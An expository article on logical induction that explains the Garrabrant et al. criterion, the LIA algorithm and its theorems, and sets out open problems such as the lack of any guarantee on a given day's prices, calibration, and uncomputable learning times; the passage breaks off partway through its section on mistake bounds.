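# Known Shortcomings and Unsolved Problems of Logical Induction

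## What a logical inductor is and what it is proved to do

Logical induction is a theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, California, presented it as a partial solution to this old problem. The theory consists of a condition on sequences of probabilities, an algorithm that produces a sequence meeting the condition, and many theorems about any sequence that meets it.

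The problem concerns logical uncertainty, which can be removed by thinking for longer, without observing anything new. Suppose a computer is running a program that computes whether the 87,653rd digit of π is odd or even. An observer who knows the program in full but has not done the calculation is still unsure of the output. If the output instead depended on an input fixed by a coin toss out of sight, the observer's uncertainty would be empirical, and only looking at the coin would remove it.

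### Why ordinary probability cannot be unsure of a digit of π

The trouble comes from the rule that if A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. Let φ be the sentence "the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7". If φ is true, a finite calculation proves it from the axioms of arithmetic, so every statement of arithmetic implies it, including "1 + 1 = 2". Since "1 + 1 = 2" has probability 1, φ must too. If φ is false, the same argument applies to its negation, so φ must have probability 0. A sensible person without a computer would give φ a probability of about 10%, which violates the laws of probability in either case.

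Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, reaches the same conclusion with a different argument, using the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of π as the example. If the axioms of Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the natural numbers, are given probability 1, then a set of probabilities that obeys the usual laws amounts to a probability distribution over the models of Peano arithmetic. These models are the mathematical structures in which the axioms hold. They differ on some sentences, which allows some uncertainty, but they agree on every theorem, including the value of each digit of π.

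One response is to enforce the rule about implication only once somebody has proved it. Ian Hacking suggested a version of this relaxation in 1967, and Paul Christiano suggested another in 2014. This relaxation does not settle what the probabilities should be before someone finds the proof, which is the period we care about.

Garrabrant and colleagues start from betting. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti defended the laws of probability by arguing that someone whose betting odds break those laws will accept a set of bets that loses money however things turn out. This is called a Dutch book argument. Avoiding every such set is too strict a standard for a reasoner with limited computing power, because a bookmaker who knows one theorem that the reasoner doesn't can construct one. The 2016 theory loosens the standard in two ways. It considers only bookmakers whose strategies a computer can work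 out quickly, and it lets the reasoner lose some money to them, as long as the loss doesn't grow without limit while the bookmaker runs only a limited risk.

### The parts of the definition

The *base theory* Γ is the set of axioms whose theorems the reasoner is learning about, usually Peano arithmetic. A *deductive process* D releases established sentences day by day. It is a computable sequence of finite sets, D₁ ⊆ D₂ ⊆ D₃ ⊆ …, where Dₙ contains everything released up to day n. In the standard example, Dₙ contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic that has a proof of at most n characters. Another example is a community of mathematicians who submit machine-checked proofs to a shared database. The process can be arbitrarily slow and need not search for proofs cleverly, but it must be complete, meaning that its sentences eventually rule out all assignments of true and false that conflict with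 Γ, and no others.

While D runs, the reasoner posts *prices*. The price Pₙ(φ), a rational number between 0 and 1, is what a share in φ costs on day n. A share is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if φ is false, so a price of 75 cents expresses a probability of 75%. The reasoner must buy and sell at the posted prices, and a computer program must be able to generate the whole sequence P₁, P₂, P₃, ….

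A *trader* is a rule for betting against these prices. For each day n it supplies a strategy of the form

Tₙ = ξ₁·(φ₁ − Pₙ(φ₁)) + … + ξₖ·(φₖ − Pₙ(φₖ)).

Each bracket represents buying one share at the day's price, and each ξ is the number of shares bought, with a negative number meaning a sale. Each ξ is a formula that combines the prices through day n using addition, multiplication, maxima and a safe form of division. A trader is *efficiently computable* if a program can write down its strategy for day n in time polynomial in n.

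Formulas of this sort are continuous, which means a small change in the prices makes only a small change in the order. The restriction matters because the prices on day n have to take account of that day's trades, which depend on those prices. One example is a sentence χ that reads "the price of χ on day n is below 50 cents". This sentence is true if χ costs less than 50 cents, so buying it makes money, and false otherwise, so selling it makes money. If a trader could switch abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents, the reasoner would have no price at which trade stops. A continuous trader's order has to pass through zero between buying and selling, so the reasoner can set the price at that point.

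The definition also needs a way to value shares in sentences that have not yet been settled. A *world* is any assignment of true or false to all the sentences of the language. It is *plausible* on day n if it makes every sentence in Dₙ true and treats "and", "or" and "not" correctly. "The 87,653rd digit of π is a 7" and "the 87,653rd digit of π is an 8" cannot both be true, but the logic of "and", "or" and "not" alone does not rule this out, so worlds in which both are true remain plausible until D has released enough sentences to exclude them. For any finite set of sentences, a computer can check plausibility by running through truth tables, whereas no program can do the same for consistency with Peano arithmetic.

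Now add up everything a trader has bought and sold by day n, cash included, and work out what the total is worth in each plausible world W. The trader *exploits* the prices if the set of values

{ W(T₁ + T₂ + … + Tₙ) : n ≥ 1, W plausible on day n }

has a lower bound and no upper bound. Suppose, for instance, that the reasoner prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents for ever, and a trader buys one share a day. If D releases the sentence on day t, the trader has until then put at most 50 cents times t at risk. From that day on every share is worth $1 in every plausible world, so after n days the trader is ahead by 50 cents times n.

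A trader can also exploit prices without owning shares of any sentence that D ever confirms. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of two unprovable sentences, φ and ψ, for which "φ or ψ" is a theorem. Ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents cost $5 together. Once D has released "φ or ψ", at least one of the two sentences is true in every plausible world, so the shares are worth at least $10.

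Prices satisfy the *logical induction criterion* relative to a deductive process D if no efficiently computable trader exploits them relative to D. In terms of the set above, this means that whenever an efficiently computable trader's values have a lower bound, they also have an upper bound. A *logical inductor* is any sequence of prices that satisfies the criterion, and a logical inductor over Γ is one whose deductive process is complete for Γ. Efficiency is measured by polynomial time for convenience. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a shorter account, notes that the definition does not depend on this choice.

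### A trader that buys both sides

Suppose that every day the reasoner prices φ at 50 cents and its negation, not-φ, at 30 cents. These prices sum to 0.8, but the laws of probability require them to sum to 1. A trader can buy one share of each every day for 80 cents. Exactly one of φ and not-φ is true in every plausible world, even on the first day, before D has released anything of interest, so each pair is worth exactly $1 and earns the trader 20 cents. After n days, the trader has gained 20n cents in every plausible world. Because the trader never risks a loss and its gain grows without bound, it exploits the prices, and the reasoner is not a logical inductor.

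The sentence φ might be about a digit of π or about whether some enormous computation halts, and the trader needs no view on whether it is true. Garrabrant and colleagues count this among the main ideas of their framework. In older schemes for pooling expert advice, each expert forecasts the world, whereas a trader only needs to spot one kind of inconsistency in the pooled forecast.

The simple trader has a weakness, because it would lose money if the two prices ever summed to more than 1. A better one looks at the shortfall first. Let

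gₙ = max(0, 1 − Pₙ(φ) − Pₙ(not-φ)),

and let the trader buy gₙ pairs on day n. This is a continuous formula in the prices, so the rules allow it. With prices that sum to 0.8 the trader buys a fifth of a pair and makes a fifth of 20 cents, which is 4 cents. In general it makes gₙ² dollars on day n and never loses. It therefore exploits the prices unless the sum g₁² + g₂² + g₃² + … is finite. For a logical inductor that sum must be finite, and so the shortfall must shrink to zero. A mirror-image trader, which sells pairs when the prices sum to more than 1, takes care of any excess.

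By the same arithmetic, if the prices sum to 0.8 for a hundred days and to 1 from then on, the first trader gains $20. This does not violate the criterion, because the gain is bounded.

### LIA, an algorithm that meets the criterion

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that for every deductive process there are computable prices that no efficient trader can exploit. They construct such prices with an algorithm called LIA, which starts from a list that includes every efficiently computable trader. A "trading firm" pools these traders, adding the kth on day k. It runs one copy of each trader for every whole-dollar budget b, cutting back the copy's trades so that it never loses more than b dollars in any plausible world. Each copy gets the weight 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ, so later traders and larger budgets count for less. Every day a "market maker" takes the firm's combined order, which is still a function of prices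 not yet fixed, and searches for prices at which that order gains almost nothing. Such prices exist because, by Brouwer's fixed point theorem, the continuous rule "raise a price where the firm would buy, lower it where the firm would sell" leaves some prices unchanged. At those prices the firm buys only at $1 and sells only at $0, so it cannot profit in any world. A brute-force search over rational numbers comes close enough to limit the firm's gain on day n to 2⁻ⁿ dollars, so its total gain stays below $1. If some efficient trader did exploit these prices, one of its budgeted copies would too. The firm owns a fixed fraction of that copy and can lose at most $2 on all the others together, so its total gain would grow without limit, contradicting the $1 bound.

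LIA is one of many logical inductors. The theorems below follow from the criterion alone, so they hold for every logical inductor, assuming Γ is consistent and D is complete for it.

### Pricing the nth sentence on day n

Several of the theorems are about an infinite sequence of sentences φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, …. Their prices can be arranged in a table with a row for each sentence and a column for each day. These theorems describe the diagonal of the table, whose nth entry is Pₙ(φₙ), the price of φₙ on day n.

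To express agreement along the diagonal, Garrabrant and colleagues write

xₙ ≈ₙ yₙ

when the difference xₙ − yₙ tends to 0 as n grows. So "Pₙ(φₙ) ≈ₙ 1" means that the price of the nth sentence on day n comes as close to 1 as one likes and stays that close, once n is large enough. Suppose now that the sentences φₙ come with target probabilities pₙ, and that a program can write down both in time polynomial in n. The prices assign pₙ to φₙ *in a timely manner* if Pₙ(φₙ) ≈ₙ pₙ. Spelled out, for every margin ε > 0 there is a day N such that Pₙ(φₙ) differs from pₙ by less than ε for all n > N.

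"Timely" is relative to when a sentence is proved. Suppose the shortest proof of φₙ is 10ⁿ characters long. The standard deductive process then releases φₙ on day 10ⁿ, but the diagonal price is set on day n. For the sixth sentence, the price is set on day 6 and the proof arrives on day 1,000,000. The definition does not limit how large N may be.

Checking the nth sentence on day n is an arbitrary but largely harmless convention. If a program can efficiently list φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, …, another can efficiently list only the even-numbered sentences, φ₂, φ₄, φ₆, …. Any theorem about efficiently listable sequences also applies to this new sequence, where it concerns φ₂ₙ on day n. The same argument works for the square-numbered sentences, or for any other polynomial schedule.

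### What every logical inductor does

**Convergence.** For every sentence φ, the price Pₙ(φ) converges to a limit, denoted P∞(φ). If it did not, it would swing forever between some lower level and some higher one. A trader programmed with both levels could buy a share whenever the price fell below the lower level and sell it whenever the price rose above the higher one, without having to predict when the next swing would come. If it never held more than one share at a time, its risk would stay bounded, and each completed swing would add at least a fixed amount to its cash.

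**Coherence in the limit.** The limiting beliefs P∞ form a probability distribution over all the ways of completing Γ. Every theorem of Γ has limiting probability 1, and every sentence Γ refutes has limiting probability 0. If Γ proves that two sentences are not both true, the limiting probability of "one or the other" is the sum of their separate limiting probabilities. In the limit, a logical inductor is therefore logically omniscient and has no doubts about digits of π. The proof uses traders much like the one that bought φ and not-φ.

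Converging to 1 on theorems and 0 on refutable sentences is a modest achievement on its own. A program can do it by pricing every sentence at 0, searching for proofs, and raising a sentence's price to 1 when it finds one. Logical inductors are interesting because of the prices they assign before a proof is found.

**Provability induction.** If a program can efficiently write down a sequence of sentences φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, …, all of them theorems of Γ, then Pₙ(φₙ) ≈ₙ 1. If all of them are refutable, then Pₙ(φₙ) ≈ₙ 0. The sentences may take arbitrarily long to prove. For example, a program might run for an enormous time on each input n and always output 0, 1 or 2, without Γ proving this in general. For each single n, the sentence "on input n the output is 0, 1 or 2" is still a theorem, because running the program verifies it. These sentences are short, so the price of the nth one on day n approaches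 1 as n grows, however much longer the run takes.

*Logical Induction* compares the situation to G. H. Hardy receiving formulas without proofs from Srinivasa Ramanujan. After checking enough of them, Hardy would come to trust the next one before checking it. In the market, a trader enforces the pattern by buying φₙ whenever it costs less than 1 − ε on day n. The trader never holds more than one share's worth of unconfirmed sentences, and it waits for D to confirm what it holds before buying again. Every confirmed share earns at least ε. If the price were below 1 − ε infinitely often, the trader's profits would grow without bound.

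**Learning pseudorandom frequencies.** This theorem gives the 10% probability. Let φₙ be the sentence that digit number Ack(n, n) of π is a 7, where Ack is the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that nobody could compute these digits. Some of these sentences are theorems and the rest are refutable, so provability induction does not apply to the sequence as a whole. The theorem instead applies to sequences that look random to anyone with limited computing power.

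Garrabrant and colleagues define pseudorandomness using rules that select sentences by giving the nth sentence a weight wₙ between 0 and 1. An efficient program must be able to write down the formula for wₙ, which may depend continuously on the prices up to day n. The weights must add up to infinity, so that the rule never effectively stops selecting. A sequence of decidable sentences φ₁, φ₂, … is *pseudorandom with frequency p* if, under every such rule, the weighted share of true sentences among the first n tends to p. If a program can efficiently write down such a sequence, a logical inductor's prices satisfy Pₙ(φₙ) ≈ₙ p.

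If the far digits of π are pseudorandom in this sense, the price of "digit number Ack(n, n) is a 7" therefore approaches 10 cents along the diagonal. If it kept dropping to 7 cents, a trader could buy each time. About one share in ten would eventually pay $1, for an average profit of 3 cents a share, and a cap on the number of undecided shares would keep the risk bounded. The price of each individual sentence still ends at 0 or 1 once D has worked out the digit. The theorem assumes that the digits are unpredictable and does not help prove it. Provability induction is the special case in which p is 1 or 0.

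**Non-dogmatism.** If Γ does not prove φ, then P∞(φ) is less than 1, and if Γ does not refute φ, then P∞(φ) is greater than 0. An *independent sentence*, one that Γ neither proves nor refutes, therefore has a limiting probability strictly between 0 and 1. Suppose the price of such a sentence φ sank towards 0. A trader with $1 could spend up to 50 cents on one share when the price fell below 50 cents, up to 25 cents on another when it fell below 25, and so on, acquiring an unlimited number of shares for its dollar. Because Γ does not refute φ, on every day there is some plausible world where φ is true and each share is worth $1. The trader therefore exploits the prices, even though D never confirms φ and no share ever pays out.

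The statement "Peano arithmetic is consistent" shows how this theorem and provability induction are compatible. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, Peano arithmetic cannot prove the statement, so a logical inductor over Peano arithmetic gives it a limiting price below 1. But for any given length, Peano arithmetic proves that no proof of a contradiction has that many symbols or fewer, since a finite search would confirm it. So for any computable function f, however fast it grows, the price on day n of "no proof of a contradiction from Peano arithmetic has f(n) or fewer symbols" tends to 1.

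Non-dogmatism applies only in the limit, so on a given day a logical inductor may price an unproved sentence at exactly 0 or 1. Garrabrant and colleagues value the property because a reasoner whose limiting beliefs give a sentence some probability can condition on it and obtain a coherent set of beliefs, whereas conditioning on a sentence with probability 0 causes problems.

The 2016 paper proves many other results, including theorems on calibration, on a logical inductor's accuracy about its own current prices, and on its trust in its later prices. Another result generalises the example of the trader that bought both sides. It applies to any efficiently written sequence of equal-sized groups of sentences for which Γ proves that exactly one sentence in each group is true. For large n, the prices in the nth group sum to nearly 1 on day n. The ten possible values of digit number Ack(n, n) form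 such a group, so their prices come to sum to nearly 1 whether or not the digits are pseudorandom.

The criterion does not settle how good the prices are on any particular day, how fast they improve, or how far probabilities conditional on a false sentence can be trusted. It also leaves open how much the results depend on the choice of deductive process, base theory and traders, how to combine logical reasoning with observation, and which starting beliefs would be good and how proofs should change them.

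## What the guarantees leave open on any given day

Suppose someone running a logical inductor wants to know today how likely it is that the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of π is a 7. The inductor assigns a price to that sentence, but no theorem that holds for all logical inductors restricts what today's price can be, and this lack of restriction itself follows from a theorem.

### Changing the prices on finitely many days

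If two computable sequences of prices, P and P′, agree on all but finitely many days, then P is a logical inductor if and only if P′ is. Garrabrant and colleagues call this theorem closure under finite perturbations. In their example, a logical inductor is still a logical inductor after the price of every sentence on day 23 is changed to 0.

On day 23 this reasoner prices shares of "1 + 1 = 2" at $0. A trader that takes 1,000 of them risks nothing and makes $1,000 once D has released the sentence. Other traders take more shares, and for any sum of money, some trader makes more than that on day 23. But a trader exploits the prices only if its gains have no upper bound. Day 23 adds only a finite sum to each trader's gains, because the trader's order for that day is a fixed formula that comes out as a finite number of shares.

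The general proof works in the same way. Suppose a trader T exploits P′, and suppose P and P′ agree from day N onwards. Let a second trader, T′, place against P the same orders that T places against P′. From day N the two traders buy the same shares at the same prices. Before day N their results may differ, but only by some fixed amount c, so for every day n and every world W

| W(T₁ + … + Tₙ) − W(T′₁ + … + T′ₙ) | ≤ c.

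Changing each number in a set by at most c does not affect whether the set is bounded below or above. So T′ exploits P, and P is not a logical inductor either. However, T might keep using old prices forever, for example by buying each day a number of shares equal to the price of φ on day 1. Garrabrant and colleagues handle this by writing the early prices that T used into T′ as constants.

The same argument works for numbers other than 23 and prices other than 0. The sentence about the 10¹⁰⁰th digit is decidable, so D settles it on some day t, after only finitely many days. So for any rational price between 0 and 1, some logical inductor gives the sentence that price on every day before t. One prices it at 99 cents until then, another prices it at 1 cent, and every theorem in the previous section holds for both.

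LIA also has this problem, even though it is a definite program and nobody tampers with its prices. Its prices depend on the order in which it lists traders and candidate prices, and the construction leaves both orders open. The list of traders only has to include every efficiently computable trader somewhere. If the first thousand entries are programs that never place an order, the trading firm, which adds one trader a day, does nothing for a thousand days. Any prices then pass the market maker's test, and LIA posts whichever ones its search tries first.

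### Convergence, timely learning and accuracy today

It is easy to confuse three claims about a logical inductor's prices.

| Claim | Exact form | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The price of one sentence converges | For each φ and each ε > 0 there is a day N after which Pₙ(φ) stays within ε of P∞(φ) | True of every logical inductor |
| Prices along a sequence become right | For each efficiently computable sequence of theorems φ₁, φ₂, … and each ε > 0 there is a day N such that Pₙ(φₙ) > 1 − ε for all n > N | True of every logical inductor |
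| Beliefs are good today | On today's date n, the price Pₙ(φ) is a sensible one | False of some logical inductors, whatever φ and n are |

In the row about sequences, N depends on the sequence as well as on ε, and the theorem gives no upper bound on N. Garrabrant and colleagues strengthen the result with a theorem they call persistence of knowledge. If the limiting price of φₙ approaches pₙ as n grows, then the largest gap between Pₘ(φₙ) and pₙ on any day m from n onwards also shrinks to 0. The price of φₙ therefore stays close to pₙ from day n onwards, but again only when n is large enough.

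Someone can try to apply the sequence theorems to a single conjecture φ by finding a sequence that contains it. The simplest is φ, φ, φ, …, which a program can write down efficiently. If φ is a theorem, provability induction then gives Pₙ(φ) → 1, which is just convergence again.

Placing φ in a sequence of similar sentences is a better approach, but no theorem guarantees that φ's price will become reasonable before anyone could settle φ by computation. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example "prg(32) = 17", where prg is some program. This sentence belongs to the sequences "prg(n) = 17" and "prg(32) = n", among many others. They explain that they prove theorems about sequences because these relate a single sentence to others like it, so that its price becomes reasonable, "hopefully" before anyone could simply run prg on 32. But "prg(32) = 17" is entry 32 in the first sequence, and if N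 is 1,000 for that sequence, the theorem does not cover it. Padding the sequence so that the sentence comes at entry 2,000 does not help, because the padded sequence has its own N.

For a single conjecture, the only guarantee is that the price converges, and in general no program can compute how long this takes. A crude program that prices every sentence at 0 until it finds a proof also converges to the right price for every theorem and refutable sentence. By this standard, the logical inductor does better only on independent sentences, and the guarantee doesn't specify their limiting prices.

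The user also can't speed LIA up by telling it which sentence matters. Garrabrant and colleagues see no obvious way to direct its computation toward a particular question, since LIA does not select which sentences to work on. They speculate that a separate algorithm with limited resources might use a partly trained logical inductor to identify which other facts bear on the question.

### Prices of 0 and 1 before a proof

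The statistician Dennis Lindley gave the name Cromwell's rule to the advice never to assign probability 0 or 1 to anything except logical truths and falsehoods. The reason for the rule is that, under Bayes' theorem, a Bayesian who assigns φ probability 0 can never raise it, because the probability of φ given any evidence E is P(φ and E)/P(E), which is still 0. Garrabrant and colleagues, in slides their co-author Andrew Critch presented in 2016, list a corresponding rule for mathematics among the traditional requirements on good reasoning, that one should not be certain about a claim until somebody has proved or disproved it.

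Logical inductors do not meet this demand, as the example of day 23 shows. LIA violates it every day, even without any tampering. Each day it lists prices for finitely many sentences, and every other sentence has price 0. Those other sentences include infinitely many theorems, and infinitely many sentences whose negations also have price 0. A price of 0 from LIA may therefore mean only that the sentence is not yet on the list.

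A premature price of 0 or 1 does less damage to a logical inductor than to a Bayesian, because LIA searches for new prices each day instead of conditioning the old ones. A sentence can be priced at 0 on Monday and 0.40 on Tuesday. Garrabrant and colleagues accept that a logical inductor may for a while be completely certain of something unwarranted, such as that Euclid's fifth postulate follows from the other four, but it always corrects such errors eventually.

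By the non-dogmatism theorem, the limiting beliefs give every independent sentence a probability strictly between 0 and 1. Because prices converge to these beliefs, the daily price of an independent sentence also stays away from 0 and 1 from some day on. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore count non-dogmatism among the requirements they have met, though they allow that people may disagree about how well a method meets a requirement it satisfies only asymptotically.

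### Calibration and bias

If the theory does not guarantee that today's price is accurate, a user might look at the inductor's track record. A forecaster is well calibrated if about 80% of the sentences it prices near 80 cents are true, and likewise for other prices. But calibration alone is easy to fake. Suppose a reasoner has priced 100 sentences at 80 cents and only 70 of them are true. If it then prices another 50 sentences at 80 cents, knowing they are true, 120 of the 150 are true, which is exactly 80%.

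Garrabrant and colleagues therefore ask for more. They test the prices with the same selection rules, and the same kind of weights wₙ, that define pseudorandomness. For a sequence of decidable sentences, let tₙ be 1 if Γ proves φₙ and 0 if Γ refutes it. The bias up to day n is the weighted average error

Biasₙ = [w₁(P₁(φ₁) − t₁) + … + wₙ(Pₙ(φₙ) − tₙ)] / (w₁ + … + wₙ).

A positive bias means the prices have been too high on average. The theorem of *recurring unbiasedness* is that, for any efficiently computable sequence of decidable sentences and any such weights, 0 is a limit point of the bias, so for every ε > 0 the bias is within ε of 0 on infinitely many days. If the bias converges, it converges to 0, but it need not converge.

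A theorem about calibration follows if the weights pick out the days on which the price of φₙ lies between a and b, provided the weights add up to infinity. The share of true sentences on those days then has a limit point between a and b, and if the share converges, that point is its limit.

The proof shows why the theorem is no stronger. If the bias stayed below some negative level from some day on, a trader could profit by buying long runs of these sentences, which would be underpriced on average. The bias cannot stay above a positive level either, because a trader could then profit by selling. As the total weight grows, each new day moves the average less, so a bias that keeps changing sign has to pass close to 0, but nothing prevents it from moving away again.

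Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate this with a sequence of sentences whose truth values come in clusters. The first sentence states that digit number Ack(1, 1) of π is even. The next ten all state the same about digit number Ack(2, 2), the next hundred about digit number Ack(3, 3), and so on, with each cluster ten times as long as the last. Someone who cannot predict these digits should price every sentence at 50 cents.

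If every sentence has weight 1 and the cluster of a thousand, sentences 112 to 1,111, turns out true, then more than 90% of the first 1,111 sentences are true and the bias is below −0.4. If the next ten thousand are false, fewer than 10% of the first 11,111 sentences are true and the bias is above +0.4. The bias passes through 0 somewhere between day 2,000 and day 2,222, so the reasoner briefly looks well calibrated. If even and odd digits both keep turning up, these swings never get smaller, even though 50 cents was the right price every time.

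So convergence is missing partly because track records are a flawed measure. A natural correction would be to judge each price given how the earlier sentences came out. Garrabrant and colleagues reject this because the earlier n − 1 sentences can come out in 2ⁿ⁻¹ ways, and small errors in that many conditional probabilities would make the resulting price useless.

*Logical Induction* still recovers the right prices for the clusters in another way. The argument uses only *patient* rules, which put no more than a fixed total weight on the sentences between any day n and a later day f(n). If f(n) is far enough beyond n, a patient rule cannot put much weight on any one cluster, however long it is. Provided the parity of these digits is unpredictable, the weighted share of true sentences tends to one half under every patient rule. A further theorem then gives Pₙ(φₙ) ≈ₙ 0.5, even though the track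 record never settles.

The reasoner needs prompt feedback for the bias itself to converge to 0. Suppose the weights are zero except on certain days f(1) < f(2) < f(3) < …, and a computer can determine whether each selected day's φ is true in time proportional to the number of the next selected day. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that Biasₙ ≈ₙ 0 under these conditions.

Their trader starts with $1, stakes up to a small fraction ε of its current wealth on each selected sentence, in proportion to the weight, and sells its shares on the next selected day. By then the truth is computable, so for late enough sentences the price is already close to 0 or 1. Because the trader always bets a fraction of what it has, its gains multiply, and at each selected day

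log(wealth) ≥ ε · (total weight so far) · (−Bias − 2ε) − C

for some constant C. Whenever the bias falls below −3ε, the right-hand side is at least ε² times the total weight, minus C. If that happens infinitely often, even for a moment each time, the trader's wealth has no upper bound. This is why prompt feedback rules out the swings that recurring unbiasedness allows.

In the clustered sequence, a rule that selects both sentence 112 and sentence 113 fails the condition, since nobody can compute digit number Ack(4, 4) in a day. An acceptable rule has to skip enormous stretches of the sequence. Garrabrant and colleagues make the general point in the slides, where they list calibration among the things a gambler needs less than one might think to avoid exploitation. As far as they could tell at the time, it was necessary only for bets that are settled quickly enough. All these results also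 concern long-run averages, which no finite number of days can affect, so they do not guarantee a good record up to today.

### The comparison with Solomonoff induction

A defender of the theory can reply that the guarantee for Solomonoff induction also allows finitely many errors. Solomonoff induction, Ray Solomonoff's 1964 scheme for predicting a stream of observations, considers every computable hypothesis, gives more weight to simpler ones and updates by Bayes' theorem. No computer can run it, but many people treat it as an ideal of empirical reasoning, and Garrabrant and colleagues regard it as the right comparison for logical induction. It is guaranteed to predict as well as any computable predictor, apart from a constant amount of error that may fall on any days. The prediction for day 23 depends on the programming language used to measure simplicity, and a perverse choice of language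 can make that prediction almost arbitrarily bad.

Solomonoff induction limits the total amount of error, but the logical induction criterion sets no comparable limit. Suppose the true hypothesis determines every observation and starts with weight 2⁻¹⁰⁰. Solomonoff induction's mixture of hypotheses then always gives the whole sequence of observations so far a probability of at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰. Each day on which the mixture gives the actual observation a probability of one half or less cuts the probability of the whole sequence at least in half, so there can be at most 100 such days.

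Logical inductors tolerate an error on a single day better than Solomonoff's predictor does. If someone alters Solomonoff's predictor so that it gives probability 0 to what actually happens on day 23, the whole stream has probability 0 from then on, however well the predictor does later. A logical inductor altered in the same way is still a logical inductor.

The strength of the defence also depends on what the user needs. Someone forecasting an endless stream of observations can tolerate a finite number of bad days, because infinitely many predictions are still to come. But if the user cares about a single decidable conjecture, they need a good probability before it is proved or disproved, and all of the finitely many days before then could be bad.

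## How fast a logical inductor learns

A logical inductor's price for a sentence today may be worthless, and no program can compute, for every sentence, how many days a user must wait for a better one. This is true of every logical inductor. LIA does obey a weaker kind of bound, which limits the total money it can lose through its mistakes.

### No program can say how long to wait

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no program can compute a general bound on how long a logical inductor takes to become confident in a theorem, as long as Γ can represent computable functions, which Peano arithmetic can. Such a bound would be a function f that takes a sentence φ and a margin ε and returns a day number. If Γ proves φ, then Pₙ(φ) > 1 − ε must hold on every day n after day f(φ, ε). If Γ does not prove φ, f may return any number.

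Their proof turns f into a program that decides whether Γ proves φ. The program alternates between two searches:

- The *proof search* goes through the proofs of Γ one by one. If it finds a proof of φ, the program answers "provable".
- The *price search* goes through all pairs of positive whole numbers n and b. If it finds a pair with n > f(φ, 1/b) and Pₙ(φ) ≤ 1 − 1/b, the program answers "not provable".

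A computer can carry out both searches, because f and the prices are computable. The price search looks for a day on which the price of φ is below the minimum that f sets for theorems.

If Γ proves φ, the proof search eventually finds a proof, and the guarantee on f ensures that the price search finds nothing. If Γ does not prove φ, the proof search finds nothing. In that case, non-dogmatism implies that P∞(φ) is less than 1, and therefore less than 1 − 1/b for some b. The price then stays below 1 − 1/b from some day on, so the price search succeeds once it reaches such a day later than f(φ, 1/b). The program therefore always stops with the right answer. But no program can decide provability in a consistent theory of this strength, so f cannot be computable.

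The argument needs non-dogmatism only for independent sentences, since the price of a refutable sentence falls to 0 anyway. Without non-dogmatism, it would fail for a crude program that prices every sentence at $1 until it finds a refutation. For this program f is trivial to compute, because every theorem costs $1 from the first day and f can always return 0. But independent sentences also cost $1 forever, so the price search never stops on them and f does not help decide provability.

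The same result applies to the theorems about sequences. By provability induction, there is a day N after which the price of the nth theorem on day n exceeds 1 − ε. If a program could compute N from ε and the program that lists the sequence, it could do so for the constant sequence φ, φ, φ, …, and its answers would give a computable f, which the result rules out.

Alex, a commenter on the online post *some criticisms of the logical induction paper*, gives a related argument that does not assume non-dogmatism. Suppose a program could say, for every sentence, how long to wait until its price is within a quarter of its limit. After that wait, the price would be above 50 cents for every theorem and below 50 cents for every refutable sentence. A program could then sort all sentences into two piles, with the theorems in one and the refutable sentences in the other, which logicians have proved no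 program can do. The argument applies to any computable prices that converge to 1 on theorems and to 0 on refutable sentences, whatever criterion they satisfy.

### A bound on what LIA can lose

The trading firm runs a copy of trader k with budget b. Let G be the net value of all that copy's trades up to any given day, in any world plausible on that day. A short calculation gives an upper limit on G.

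The market maker's daily limits of 2⁻ⁿ dollars keep the firm's total gain below $1. The copy in question has weight 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ and so contributes 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ·G to that total. Any other copy, with budget c and trader number j, has weight 2⁻ʲ⁻ᶜ and loses at most c dollars. Together the other copies lose the firm at most

(2⁻¹ + 2⁻² + 2⁻³ + …) × (1·2⁻¹ + 2·2⁻² + 3·2⁻³ + …) = 1 × 2 = 2 dollars.

So 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ·G − 2 < 1, which gives

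G < 3·2ᵏ⁺ᵇ.

Garrabrant and colleagues use the weight 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ and the $2 only to prove that LIA meets the criterion, and do not state the bound on G.

The copy places the same orders as the original trader from day k on, as long as the trader's losses stay below b dollars in every plausible world. The bound then holds for the original trader too, except for what it earned before day k, when the firm did not yet include it.

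Suppose trader number 100 never risks as much as $1 and earns 10 cents from each mistake in the prices. Its total gain is less than 3·2¹⁰¹ dollars, or about 7.6 × 10³⁰, so it can profit from at most about 7.6 × 10³¹ mistakes. Other logical inductors need not satisfy any such formula, because changing the prices on a single day can give a trader any sum, and the result is still a logical inductor.

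The number is so large partly because this trader bets wastefully. Suppose instead that trader 100 starts with $1 and, whenever it finds a theorem priced at 90 cents or less, buys half as many shares as it has dollars. It waits for D to confirm each purchase before making the next. It never stakes more than half its money, and each confirmed purchase adds at least 5% to it. Since 1.05¹⁴⁵⁸ is more than 7.6 × 10³⁰, this trader can exploit fewer than 1,460 of LIA's mistakes. In general the limit is about 14 × (k + b + 1.6) mistakes, which grows linearly with k instead of doubling with each step down the list.

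Learning theorists call a guarantee of this form a mistake bound. *Optimal Prediction Using Expert Advice and Randomized Littlestone Dimension* credits Nick Littlestone with the first study of the best possible mistake bounds, in 1988. In the simplest case, a learner has N hypotheses, one of which is always right. It predicts whatever the majority of the surviving hypotheses predict and discards each one that is wrong. Every mistake removes at least half of the surviving hypotheses, so the learner makes at most log₂ N mistakes. Here log₂ N corresponds to k in the bound for LIA.

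### Why the number of mistakes gives no date

For a sentence that D has already released, LIA's bound gives a date by which the price must be high. Suppose D releases a theorem φ on day t, and a trader has φ and t written into its program. On each day n from day t on, the trader buys 2ⁿ shares of φ if the price is 90 cents or less, and tapers the order off to nothing at 95 cents. Since φ is true in every plausible world, the trader risks nothing, and one full order earns it at least 0.1 × 2ⁿ dollars. If this is trader number 100, one full order on day 106 or later would earn more than its lifetime limit. LIA must therefore keep φ above 90 cents from day 106 or day t, whichever is later.

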